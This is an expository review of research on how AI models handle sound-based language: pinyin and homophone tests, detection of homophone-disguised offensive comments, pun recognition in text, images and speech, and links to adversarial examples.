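Chinese allows a cleaner test than English, because a character's written form indicates much less about its sound than an English word's spelling does. Pinyin, the official romanisation, spells out each character's syllable and marks its tone. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) first tested whether models know the pinyin of 5,345 characters that have only one pronunciation. On the most common characters, most models scored 98% or more, as did people. On less common ones, GPT-4o scored 99% and people scored 72%.

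The next tests require the model to use that knowledge. In homophone recall, a program replaces every character of a well-known four-character idiom with another that sounds identical, and the model has to name the original idiom from the resulting nonsense. An English equivalent would be to recover "right of way" from "write of weigh".

In the recognition-in-context test, the model reads a sentence with a pun, picks out the pun word and names the familiar word it sounds like. In the rhyme test, it writes a sentence that rhymes with a line from a song on the last one or two syllables, without reusing the line's final characters.

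| Model | Pinyin, less common characters | Idiom from homophones | Familiar word behind a pun | Rhyme, one syllable | Rhyme, two syllables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 27.9% | 0.7% | 15.2% | 11.1% | 1.4% |
| GLM4-9B | 79.1% | 12.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 15.2% | 34.5% | 39.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 35.1% | 53.0% | 55.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 61.8% | 71.2% | 82.7% | 7.2% |
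| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.8% | 66.4% | 78.2% | 81.6% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 91.3% | 56.3% | 42.2% | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 89.3% | 80.7% | 57.4% | 83.0% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 99.7% | 97.7% | 81.3% | 97.0% | 84.8% |
| People | 72.0% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | not tested | not tested |

The models marked "reasoning" write out intermediate steps before they answer. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. The human scores are only a rough guide because they come from three Chinese students who shared 100 questions per test. The 12.6% score for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on one-syllable rhymes is suspect. The model tended to repeat sentences without purpose in that run, and it scored 65% when Yue and colleagues ran it again through an online service.

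GPT-4o was better than people at giving pinyin but clearly worse at recovering the idioms. To find out why, Yue and colleagues tested the two steps of the idiom task separately. GPT-4o gave the correct pinyin for the nonsense phrase 99.6% of the time and named the idiom from its pinyin 94.6% of the time. Doing one step after the other should therefore succeed about 94% of the time (0.996 × 0.946), but GPT-4o succeeded only 61.8% of the time when it had to go straight from the phrase to the idiom. It often failed to combine the two steps even though it had nearly all the knowledge it needed for each.

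DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.7% on the same task without any help. In the reasoning that Yue and colleagues printed, it first wrote the pinyin of each character and then looked for an idiom that matched. Liao and Shi trained Llama to do much the same thing.

The pun test supports the same conclusion. Every model found the pun word in at least 90% of the sentences, but had much more trouble naming the familiar word it plays on. A model can find the pun word from the meaning of the sentence, because that word seems out of place.

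Pinyin is still only a spelling, and it can mislead. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes rhymed "qù" with "gǔ" because both end in the letter u, but the vowel in "qù" is different and resembles the u in French "tu". Other attempts at two-syllable rhymes failed because the model misidentified the last or next-to-last character.

In the fourth test, on phonetic similarity, the model chooses which of four words sounds most like a given word. Guessing would score 25% on average. Qwen3-235B, the largest model in its family, averaged 45% without reasoning and 68% with it. With reasoning, it scored 99% when the right answer differed from the given word only in one tone, but 45% when the difference was one initial consonant. In pinyin, a change of tone alters one accent mark but no letters, so the match is easy to spot. People generally did better than the models in the main comparison, except on the tone questions.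 When the words appeared in pinyin instead of characters, most models improved, but people found the words hard to read and did worse.

The right answers in this test come from counting how many parts of the syllables match, not from asking listeners. This method treats "d" and "t" as no more alike than "d" and "h", so an answer that sounds reasonable could still be marked wrong.

### Offensive words in disguise

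Some people on Chinese social media replace offensive words with similar-sounding ones to evade filters. Readers recover the original word from the sound, a step that the models in Phun-Bench had a lot of trouble with.

In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real comments from the platform RedNote for a test set called PCR-ToxiCN. Every comment contains a sound-alike replacement. Half are offensive, and the others are mostly harmless wordplay or typing errors. The models had to classify each comment as offensive or not.

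| Model | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, reasoning | 114 | 19 | 67.2 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 107 | 34 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 157 | 6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o, given the pinyin | 125 | 9 | 65.1 |
| Flagging every comment (calculated) | 0 | 250 | 66.7 |

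The F1 score is a poor summary here because a filter that flagged every comment would score within a point of the best model. The miss rates are more useful. Even o3-mini missed 46% of the offensive comments, and GPT-4o missed 56%.

Guo and colleagues did not test the same comments with the original words restored, so these results don't measure any drop in detection caused by the disguises. Earlier work on a test set called ToxiCloakCN found that disguises made detection considerably worse, but a program generated those disguises by rule, and they were simpler than the ones people invent.

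Reasoning step by step made GPT-4o worse, which seems to contradict Phun-Bench. The results probably differ because of what the model reasons about. In an example from Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o took a disguised insult literally, as an innocent statement about a building, and concluded that it contained no offensive homophones. It never wrote down how the sentence sounds. Supplying the pinyin along with the comment helped it find 16 more offensive comments but also led to three more false alarms.

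A moderator may also want to see the original word. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, built a program called C²TU that restores it in two steps. It first looks for strings that sound like an entry in a list of known offensive words. Many of these matches are accidental, so a language model then compares the sentence before and after each possible replacement:

gain = log P(sentence with the restored word) − log P(sentence as written)

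The program makes the replacement with the largest positive gain, recalculates the remaining gains in the new context, and repeats until no gain is positive. This resembles the correction step for Mandarin speech recognition described earlier, but the word list limits where it can introduce errors.

The table gives F1 scores for restoring whole sentences, where one wrong or missing character counts as failure.

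| Method | ToxiCloakCN | COLDataset |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every match on the list | 2.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| SCOPE, further trained on offensive text | 27.0 | 59.2 |
| Simple-CSC | 41.3 | 57.4 |
| C²TU with a language model | 70.0 | 88.5 |

On ToxiCloakCN, the probability check raised the share of changed characters that were correct from about one in ten to nine in ten. But with the check, the program restored fewer of the disguised characters, 64% instead of 78%.

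C²TU outperforms GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 partly because it has a word list suited to the task, which general models lack. It can't find insults missing from that list, and its matching rules should work better on disguises a program generated by rule than on the more inventive ones in PCR-ToxiCN. Ma and colleagues recommend that a person check whatever it flags.

### Ordinary spelling mistakes

SCOPE and Simple-CSC are programs that correct ordinary typing errors in Chinese. Before its extra training, SCOPE scored only 6.3 on ToxiCloakCN. Ma and colleagues explain that typing errors are accidental and mostly occur in standard prose, while the disguises are deliberate and surrounded by unusual language. Being good at correcting typing errors therefore helps little with undoing the disguises.

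A typing error can still cause trouble for a language model because it changes the tokens as well as the letters. Swapping two letters may replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. Liao and Shi cite work from 2020 that found BERT sensitive to misspellings, and they attribute this sensitivity to its tokens.

Reading individual letters is not enough to make a model handle misspellings well. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) found that character-based translation systems failed on moderately misspelled text that people read easily. Training the systems on misspelled text made them more robust.

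More recent models also cope with odd tokens better than the BERT result might suggest. According to Liao and Shi, Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can handle words split at unusual places without doing worse on tests of understanding. Those words were spelled correctly, whereas a typing error changes the letters as well as the splits. The result suggests that when a misspelling confuses a recent model, the wrong letters matter more than the unusual splits.

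## Puns and sentences with two meanings

A pun works only if the reader sees two meanings at once, and often only the sound of a word connects them. A language model can correctly give the word's pronunciation and dictionary meanings and still fail to recognize the pun. It can also label a sentence as a pun when it isn't one, which is the more common error in tests of written puns.

*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) describes a pun in terms of a pun word, an alternative word and a sense for each. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", the pun word is "sail" and the alternative word is "sale", which doesn't appear in the sentence. This is a heterographic pun, because the two words are spelled differently. In a homographic pun, one written word has both senses, as in "I was wondering why the ball was getting bigger; then it hit me".

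To recognise the first joke, a reader has to find the pun word, think of the alternative word, and notice that the rest of the sentence supports both. "Boat" supports "sail", and "bought" supports "sale". If the sentence were about a lamp, "for sail" would just be a spelling mistake.

Puns also reverse the usual test for brittleness, in which a recogniser fails if its answer changes. Replacing the pun word usually destroys the joke, so the correct answer changes from "pun" to "not a pun", and a recogniser fails if it keeps its old answer.

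### Measuring ambiguity and distinctiveness

Kao, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *A computational model of linguistic humor in puns*, proposed two measures of how well a sentence supports two meanings. The first, ambiguity, is the entropy over the meanings m₁ and m₂, given the words of the sentence:

ambiguity = −P(m₁) × log₂ P(m₁) − P(m₂) × log₂ P(m₂)

If both meanings are equally likely, the ambiguity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum for two meanings. If one meaning has a probability of 98% and the other 2%, the ambiguity is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14 bits. Almost every reader would take the first meaning and never notice the second.

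High ambiguity doesn't make a pun, however. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" leaves open who had the telescope, but it isn't a joke. The second measure, distinctiveness, captures whether different words support the two meanings. For each meaning, the model estimates which of the other words are relevant to it. This gives two probability distributions, F₁ and F₂, and the measure adds up how far each diverges from the other:

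distinctiveness = D(F₁ ‖ F₂) + D(F₂ ‖ F₁)

Here D(F₁ ‖ F₂) is the sum of F₁ × log₂(F₁/F₂) over all possibilities. In a simplified example with invented numbers, "sail" gets 90% of its support from "boat" and 10% from "bought", while "sale" gets the reverse. Each D is then 0.9 × log₂ 9 − 0.1 × log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits, and the distinctiveness is about 5.1 bits. If both meanings got equal support from both words, the distinctiveness would be zero. The two readings of the telescope sentence get their support from much the same words, so its distinctiveness should be low.

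Kao and colleagues found that ambiguity and distinctiveness were both related to how funny people rated the sentences. Among the puns alone, distinctiveness separated the very funny ones from the mediocre ones. But a program can calculate either measure only after it has found the two meanings. For a heterographic pun, such as one that uses "sail" to suggest "sale", it must first find the similar-sounding word.

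### Joke templates

Most research on English puns goes back to SemEval-2017 Task 7, a competition organised by Miller, Hempelmann and Gurevych. Programs had to detect puns, locate the pun word and identify its two senses. According to Zangari and Marcuzzo, the competing systems were good at detecting puns, moderately good at locating the pun word and poor at identifying its senses.

*A good pun is its own reword* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cleaned up the competition's collection and tested large language models on it. The models detected puns reasonably well but struggled to explain them or write new ones, and often relied on memorised examples or shortcuts.

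Zangari and Marcuzzo corrected this collection further and compared it with two newer sets. One contains 128 puns that they gathered or invented, each paired with a version rewritten to remove the pun. For example, the rewrite of "What did the buffalo say to his son? Bison" has the answer "I do not know". The other, from the JOKER collection, pairs 632 puns with non-puns that differ by a single word.

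The researchers tested seven large language models from 2024 and early 2025, and RoBERTa-large, an older, much smaller model that they trained on part of the SemEval collection. The table gives F1 scores. For the large models, it shows the best result from several prompts.

| Model | SemEval collection | Newly gathered puns | JOKER puns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.5 | 64.0 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 86.9 | 83.3 |
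| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.3 | 79.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.6 | 77.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 87.2 | 83.6 | 79.2 |
| Answering "pun" every time (calculated) | 73.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

On the new sets, RoBERTa did slightly worse than a program that calls everything a pun. It had evidently learned to recognise the style of the old collection. Zangari and Marcuzzo plotted the model's internal vectors and found that, even before the model was trained on puns, many of the old puns formed clusters that shared a template, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". The old non-puns include proverbs such as "Better go about than fall into the ditch", which a classifier can tell from jokes by style alone.

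To find out whether large models also rely on templates, the researchers identified six templates, including "Old … never die, they just …", "I used to be … but …" and jokes that begin "Doctor, Doctor". In the old test set, 171 of the 173 texts that fit one of the six were puns. The researchers then built a set of 1,200 texts, with 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each template. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but replacing "a joke" with "chaotic" makes it a non-pun.

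Precision, the share of texts called puns that are puns, was about 15 to 21 points lower than on the old collection, according to the paper's table (its text gives 16% to 23%). Part of this drop occurs because the old test set has a higher proportion of puns, which raises precision. The share of non-puns wrongly called puns doesn't depend on that proportion. Calculated from the published accuracies, it rose from about 2% to 25% for GPT-4o and from about 23% to 45% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o generated the non-puns in the balanced set, under human supervision, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

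The templates "Old … never die", "I used to be" and "Doctor, Doctor" caused many false alarms. Sentences beginning "When the" caused few, and jokes about someone called Tom led to both false alarms and missed puns.

### Replacing the pun word

The most direct test in *Pun Unintended* removes the joke from real puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo replaced the pun word in each of 200 puns in four ways, giving 800 sentences that should no longer be puns. One of the original puns is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". The table shows the four replacements for "dragon" and, for each type of replacement, the share of the 200 sentences that three of the models correctly classified as not puns.

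| Replacement | What is wrong with it | GPT-4o | Mistral 3-24B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wyvern" | a kind of dragon, but it doesn't sound like "drag on" | 37% | 29% | 26% |
| "prolong" | means "drag on", but isn't a creature | 59% | 44% | 35% |
| "brag gone" | sounds like "dragon", but makes no sense | 33% | 37% | 11% |
| "tick" | a random word | 58% | 53% | 42% |

GPT-4o did best overall, but it still called two-thirds of the sound-alike replacements puns and rejected at most 59% of any kind of replacement. The same models recognised 89% to nearly 100% of the original puns, and rejected 85% to 99% of 100 randomly generated ordinary sentences. So the models call a sentence a pun when it looks like one, even if the word that made it a pun has been replaced.

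The low scores for "brag gone" are the least reliable because the correct label is open to dispute. A reader who recognizes "drag on" in "brag gone" has found one of the two meanings and may consider the sentence a bad pun. This objection doesn't apply to "tick" or "prolong", yet GPT-4o also called about four in ten of those sentences puns.

The models may be restoring the original joke. One altered sentence asks whether the bark of a computer-literate dog would be worse than his "octet". "Octet" is another word for "byte", which was presumably the original pun word. DeepSeek-R1 explained the pun as a play on "octet" and "bite". Those two words sound nothing alike, so the answer makes sense only if the model in effect put "byte" back.

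Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, usually inflates scores, but here it may lower them because a model that has memorised a joke can more easily fill in the missing word. Many of the puns circulate online. Separate results for the newly invented ones would help measure this effect, but the paper doesn't give any.

Zangari and Marcuzzo also took 80 false alarms from each of three models and asked five native English speakers what was wrong with the models' explanations. One explanation could contain several errors.

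| Error in the explanation | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence doesn't support one of the senses | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words don't look or sound alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word doesn't have the meaning given | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two senses are nearly the same | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In one case, a model explained the "wyvern" sentence as a play on "wizen", meaning to shrivel. It gave the correct meaning of both words, but nothing in the sentence suggests shrivelling, and the reviewers heard no resemblance between the words. Most of the errors were like this. The models generally knew what words mean, but accepted a second meaning that the sentence didn't support or a link in sound that didn't exist. (Tokenisation may contribute to the errors of sound, for the reasons given in the section on written text.)

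The human evidence behind these results is limited. In a pilot round, the reviewers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were also told that the texts were not meant to contain puns, which probably discouraged them from finding any, but several still rated a few sentences as possible puns. No one was asked to sort the original and altered sentences without knowing which was which, so it is unknown how many of the 800 a person would accept.

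### How much the prompt matters

Prompt wording has a large effect on these results. When Zangari and Marcuzzo asked GPT-4o only whether a text contained a pun, it rejected 9% of the sound-alike replacements. Adding a definition and six examples raised this to 13%, and also requiring the model to name the pun word and the alternative word raised it to 33%. That last requirement lowered the share of real puns the model recognised from 99% to 93%, a small loss compared with the improvement.

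Having to name the two words probably helps because the model must choose a specific pair, and sometimes no plausible pair exists. But it doesn't guarantee a good explanation. On the newly gathered puns that GPT-4o correctly identified, it named an average of 1.5 of the two words. Letting ordinary models reason freely before answering did not significantly improve results further on the two newer sets.

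The researchers suspect that models also give false alarms because training has made them inclined to agree with the user, so they tend to answer yes to a question such as "Is this a pun?" One way to test this is to ask the opposite question as well, as Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did in *I See What You Did There* with puns that combine a picture and a caption.

### Puns in pictures

One picture in the test set shows two pears holding hands, with the caption "We make a great pear". The pears also suggest a couple, or "pair". The set has 445 such puns and 890 non-puns. In half of the non-puns, a plain description replaces the pun word. In the other half, the caption and picture both use an unrelated object, so the picture might show two apples holding hands.

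Xu and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models. The table gives results for puns on words that sound the same. In the first two columns, each model only had to answer the question, and in the last two it also had to explain the pun and name its parts.

| Model | Puns recognised | Non-puns rejected | Puns recognised, with explanation | Non-puns rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
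| GPT-5.1 | 93.3% | 37.9% | 79.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9% | 26.8% | 96.9% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 13.4% | 96.9% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 33.2% | 84.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.0% | 1.8% | 94.3% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 96.9% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 97.2% |

A model that always gives the same answer averages 50% accuracy across puns and non-puns. LLaVA stayed at about 50% with and without explanations, so adding explanations only switched its usual answer from "pun" to "not a pun". GPT-5.1's average rose from 66% to 85% with explanations, so it got better at telling the two apart.

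These models differed even more clearly when Xu and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether the example was not a pun. LLaVA recognised only about 5% of the puns and rejected 96% of the non-puns, so under both wordings it had agreed with whatever the question suggested. GPT-5.1 rejected 58% of the non-puns, up from 38% with the original question. The wording therefore explains some of its false alarms, but it still mistook 42% of the non-puns for puns.

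GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from late 2025 and already have successors, so their scores can't be assumed to hold for current models. Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gives some idea of how quickly the problem is shrinking. On the bare question, GPT-5.1 rejected only about five percentage points more of the non-puns than GPT-4o. With explanations, it rejected 12 points more, but it also missed more of the real puns.

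As in the Chinese tests described earlier, naming the alternative word was harder than finding the pun word. When Qwen3-VL-8B recognised a sound-based pun in the explanation task, it gave the pun word in 90% of cases and the alternative word in 41%. GPT-5.1 gave them in 100% and 89% of cases. Some false explanations resemble the "octet" answer. For example, one caption and picture contained a lamp, but a model explained the joke as if the word were "fan", which would have completed a familiar phrase.

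Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is a prompt that makes the model check what is in the picture, copy the exact word from the caption and reject weak links between them. It raised the share of non-puns that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B rejected from 39% to 78%, and the model also recognised slightly more of the puns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose from 35% to 50%. GPT-5.1 already rejected 91% without the prompt and hardly changed.

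The second remedy, further training on both puns and non-puns, raised Qwen3-VL-30B's rejection rate for non-puns from 21% to 95% but lowered its recognition of puns from 94% to 73%. GPT-4o wrote the captions and another OpenAI model produced the pictures. Because the training and test examples were of the same kind, the benefit may be smaller for jokes that people drew and wrote. The main results include no human scores.

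### Ambiguity without a joke

Models may struggle to recognise double meanings even outside jokes. Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, made 1,529 sentences from 40 ambiguous ones, mostly by changing one word at a time. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the ambiguity, but "dress" removes it because a dress can't be used to see. Three people labelled half of the sentences and agreed closely.

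Four models, each with about seven billion parameters, classified sentences as ambiguous or unambiguous. On variants of sentences like the telescope one, their accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%. Gemma scored highest, but only because it labeled almost every sentence ambiguous and about half of them were. On the sentences used to test ambiguity that comes from sound, where fewer were ambiguous, its accuracy was 25%.

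Karamolegkou and colleagues then trained linear probes on the internal vectors of these models for 142 variants of the telescope sentence. The probes separated ambiguous from unambiguous variants with about 90% accuracy, using the vector of the last noun. The researchers conclude that the models have information about ambiguity but don't use it in their answers, much as some video models fail to use the motion information their encoders pass on.

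This evidence is weaker than it looks. The ambiguous variants name something a person can see with, and most of the others don't, so a probe could succeed by recognising optical instruments, without any information about the two readings. The probe also scored 60% to 70% with the vector of the first noun. These models process text from left to right, so that vector can't contain information about "telescope" or "dress". The probe must have benefited from some other clue or from unequal numbers of the two labels.

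### Spoken puns

In *Words at Play*, Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech makes a pun such as "for sail" easier to understand by letting the listener hear the link between the two words directly. They used 4,434 clips, about two-thirds of which contain puns. Most are SemEval sentences read by a speech synthesiser. The others are human recordings, some from a live pun competition in Texas.

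They tested ten models that take sound directly and four systems that first transcribe the speech and pass the text to a language model. The table gives results for the synthetic clips. The last three columns show how often a system found the second word or, when one word has two senses, both senses.

| System | Pun or not | Exact pun word | Second word sounds identical | Second word sounds similar | Two senses of one word |
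|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 45.8% | 31.8% | 27.0% | 13.5% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 64.0% | 48.0% | 60.2% | 40.6% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.0% | 48.3% | 92.1% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 78.0% | 56.6% | 85.2% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Whisper and GPT-4o | 80.3% | 62.8% | 98.4% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| Answering "pun" every time (calculated) | 67.5% | – | – | – | – |

Su and colleagues compare the first column with a chance level of 50%, but most of the sentences are puns, so a system that always answered "pun" would score 67.5%. Seven of the ten audio models did worse than that. They tended to miss puns, whereas the text models answered "pun" too often. Qwen2-Audio recognised only 39% of the puns. GPT-4o Audio recognised 96%, but correctly rejected only about two in five of the other sentences. Not all language models are therefore biased towards "pun", and the bias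 may depend on how much a model has learned about jokes.

The system using Whisper's transcript outscored GPT-4o Audio in every column of the table. This is surprising for jokes that depend on sound, because a transcript contains only one spelling of the pun. Transcription can also remove the joke, as happened with the Mandarin clips in HumourPhone. The audio models apparently gained little from the sound of the pun and interpreted the words less accurately.

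All the strong systems were much better at naming an alternative word that sounds identical than one that only sounds similar. Su and colleagues relate this to the number of candidates. Few English words have an exact homophone, while a four-letter word has about ten others that differ from it by a single sound. The model has to use the rest of the sentence to choose among them.

The models also chose words from early in the sentence too often when identifying the pun. Fewer than 10% of the pun words occur in the first 60% of the sentence, since a joke usually ends with its punchline, but most models placed more than 20% of their answers there. Instructing two models to pay particular attention to the second half improved their answers by only about two points.

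### Giving the model a list of similar words

If a model can't think of the alternative word, a program can suggest some. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PunGraph*, built a network of 46,208 words with about 760,000 links between words that sound similar. It also includes dictionary definitions. The model receives a sentence and its pun word and suggests an alternative word, and the program compares the two pronunciations:

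similarity = 1 − (number of sounds to change, add or remove) / (number of sounds in the longer word)

"Byte" and "bite" sound the same, so they score 1. "Octet" has five sounds and "bite" has three, and turning one into the other takes four changes, so they score 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If the score is below 0.6, the program takes similar-sounding words from the network and has the model choose among them. For a homographic pun, it gives the model dictionary senses to choose from instead.

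A check on sound alone would miss some forced puns. In a British pronunciation, "wyvern" and "wizen" differ in two of five sounds and score 0.6, just enough to pass, although the reviewers in the earlier study heard no similarity.

The table shows F1 scores for finding the alternative word in heterographic puns. WebPun is a new collection of about 5,700 puns from joke websites.

| Model | SemEval, alone | SemEval, with the network | WebPun, alone | WebPun, with the network |
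|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.5 | 59.2 | 32.6 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.1 | 79.9 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.8 | 83.4 | 74.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | not tested | 87.6 | not tested |

The smallest model gained the most, as one would expect if it had learned the least about pronunciation. But the size of the gains is uncertain. Su and colleagues write that they used the network only on first answers they had sorted as incorrect. If they identified these using the reference answers, the model got a second try only when its first answer was wrong, so correct answers could not get worse. In ordinary use, the program could also make correct answers wrong, as the correction step for Mandarin speech did.

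When Qwen2.5-7B still failed on a homographic pun, the network lacked the right senses in only 5.9% of cases. In 91.5%, the network included the correct option but the model chose another. For heterographic puns, the network lacked the answer in 19% of the failures. A list of candidates therefore helps a model find the second meaning, but the model still has to identify which meaning the sentence supports, which the text models that accepted "wyvern" and "tick" did poorly.

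Every sentence in these tests was a pun, and the model was given the word to examine. If a program listed similar-sounding words for every sentence, false alarms could become more common, because it would supply a candidate for "tick" as easily as for "dragon". Testing this would require non-puns, such as the altered sentences in *Pun Unintended*.

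## What these failures share with adversarial examples and distribution shift

The errors described so far begin at different steps. Stride discards values after a one-pixel shift, a long exposure averages detail away, a prior turns "sail" into "sale", and a language model accepts "tick" as a pun because the rest of the sentence looks like a joke. But researchers have proposed causes that would explain many such errors. These include ordinary inputs lying very close to a decision boundary, recognisers relying on patterns people don't perceive, and recognisers learning shortcuts that work only on data like their training data.

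If failures share a cause, a repair for one should also reduce the others, and experimenters can check whether it does.

### Boundaries close to ordinary pictures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked a network's errors under random noise to its distance from the nearest adversarial example. Suppose the boundary near a photograph is flat, and a program adds noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. If the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, the distance to the boundary is therefore

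d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away.

The noise is much longer because it adds up over all the inputs. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, its typical length is σ × √n = 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. So if random changes of length 39 cause an error once in 100 tries, a well-aimed change can cause one at only about 1/170 of that length. Improving the network's accuracy in noise moves the boundary slowly. To double the distance to the boundary, the error rate in the same noise would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

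Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula put that label 0.246 away, and the search found it at 0.189. (A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away, so the error rate for one label doesn't reveal the nearest error.)

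A flat decision boundary close to the input explains the early finding that strong random noise did far less harm than faint adversarial changes, even if adversarial examples don't form isolated "pockets."

A theorem extends part of the argument to boundaries of any shape. At least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, because it puts the typical noisy copy as far from an error as the theorem allows. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the claim about the clean photograph at their center rests on the measurements.

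Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling random noise. An MNIST network trained this way resisted small adversarial changes, but it got 78.2% of the digits right when random noise was added, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to apply a brightness threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes but not large ones.

Closeness to a decision boundary doesn't fully explain why one-pixel shifts change a model's answers. Suppose a shift typically changes each input value of a photograph by 0.05, which gives the whole change a Euclidean length of about 19. A change of that length in a random direction would cross a flat boundary 0.23 away about twice in a million tries, yet a one-pixel shift changed 5.5% of ResNet50's answers. Some photographs lie much closer to a boundary than others, but a shift also differs from a random change because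 it moves every edge in the same direction, and stride can turn that movement into a large change in the later layers.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's output. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding*, Deka, Sethi and Ali (2026) used a detector to draw boxes around the people in 263 photographs, then had CLIP choose the box that best matched a phrase. "A person" and "a human" led to different boxes in 17% of the photographs, although CLIP's vectors for the two phrases were very similar. The program always picks the highest-scoring box, so when two scores are nearly equal, a slight change in either can switch the choice. This makes the choice unstable but not necessarily wrong, because the photographs had seven candidate boxes on average and any of the people in them is a correct answer to "a person".

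The idea of distance helps little with homophones, because a perfect recording of "sail" is also a perfect recording of "sale", so no boundary can separate them. With puns, replacing "dragon" with "tick" should move the sentence across the boundary to "not a pun", but models often still classify it as a pun.

### Useful patterns that people don't see

The distance formula doesn't explain why training leaves the boundary so close. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that this happens because photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well, and training rewards a network for using them even though a small change can reverse them.

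Their definitions use two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any number computed from the picture, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive.
- It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every picture, so that each one contributes the minimum of y · f(x + δ).

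Suppose, using invented numbers, that two features of an image, the shape of the ears and a faint fur texture, both average 0.6, where positive values point to the correct class. An attacker can lower the ear feature by 0.1 and the texture feature by 1. After the attack, the ear feature still averages 0.5, but the texture feature averages −0.4 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training treats the two features as equally good because it doesn't include attacked images.

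To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made new training sets from CIFAR-10. They made one using an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's next-to-last layer responded almost as it did to the original. The result kept the original's label and mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network, the new network did well on clean pictures but had almost no robustness.

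To build another training set, a program chose a label at random for each picture and added a faint adversarial pattern that made a network answer with that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be stored with the label "cat". The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these pictures still did well on unaltered photographs. It could have learned to recognise cats only from the faint patterns, so real photographs of cats must contain them too.

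Not every adversarial example works this way. In a reply titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network can't learn anything that applies to ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful fragile features are one sufficient cause. They also accept Goh's objection that a robust useful feature mixed with a useless fragile one would fit their definition of a useful fragile feature. But a network trained on the "cat" pictures could not have learned to recognise real cats from such a mixture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposed another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

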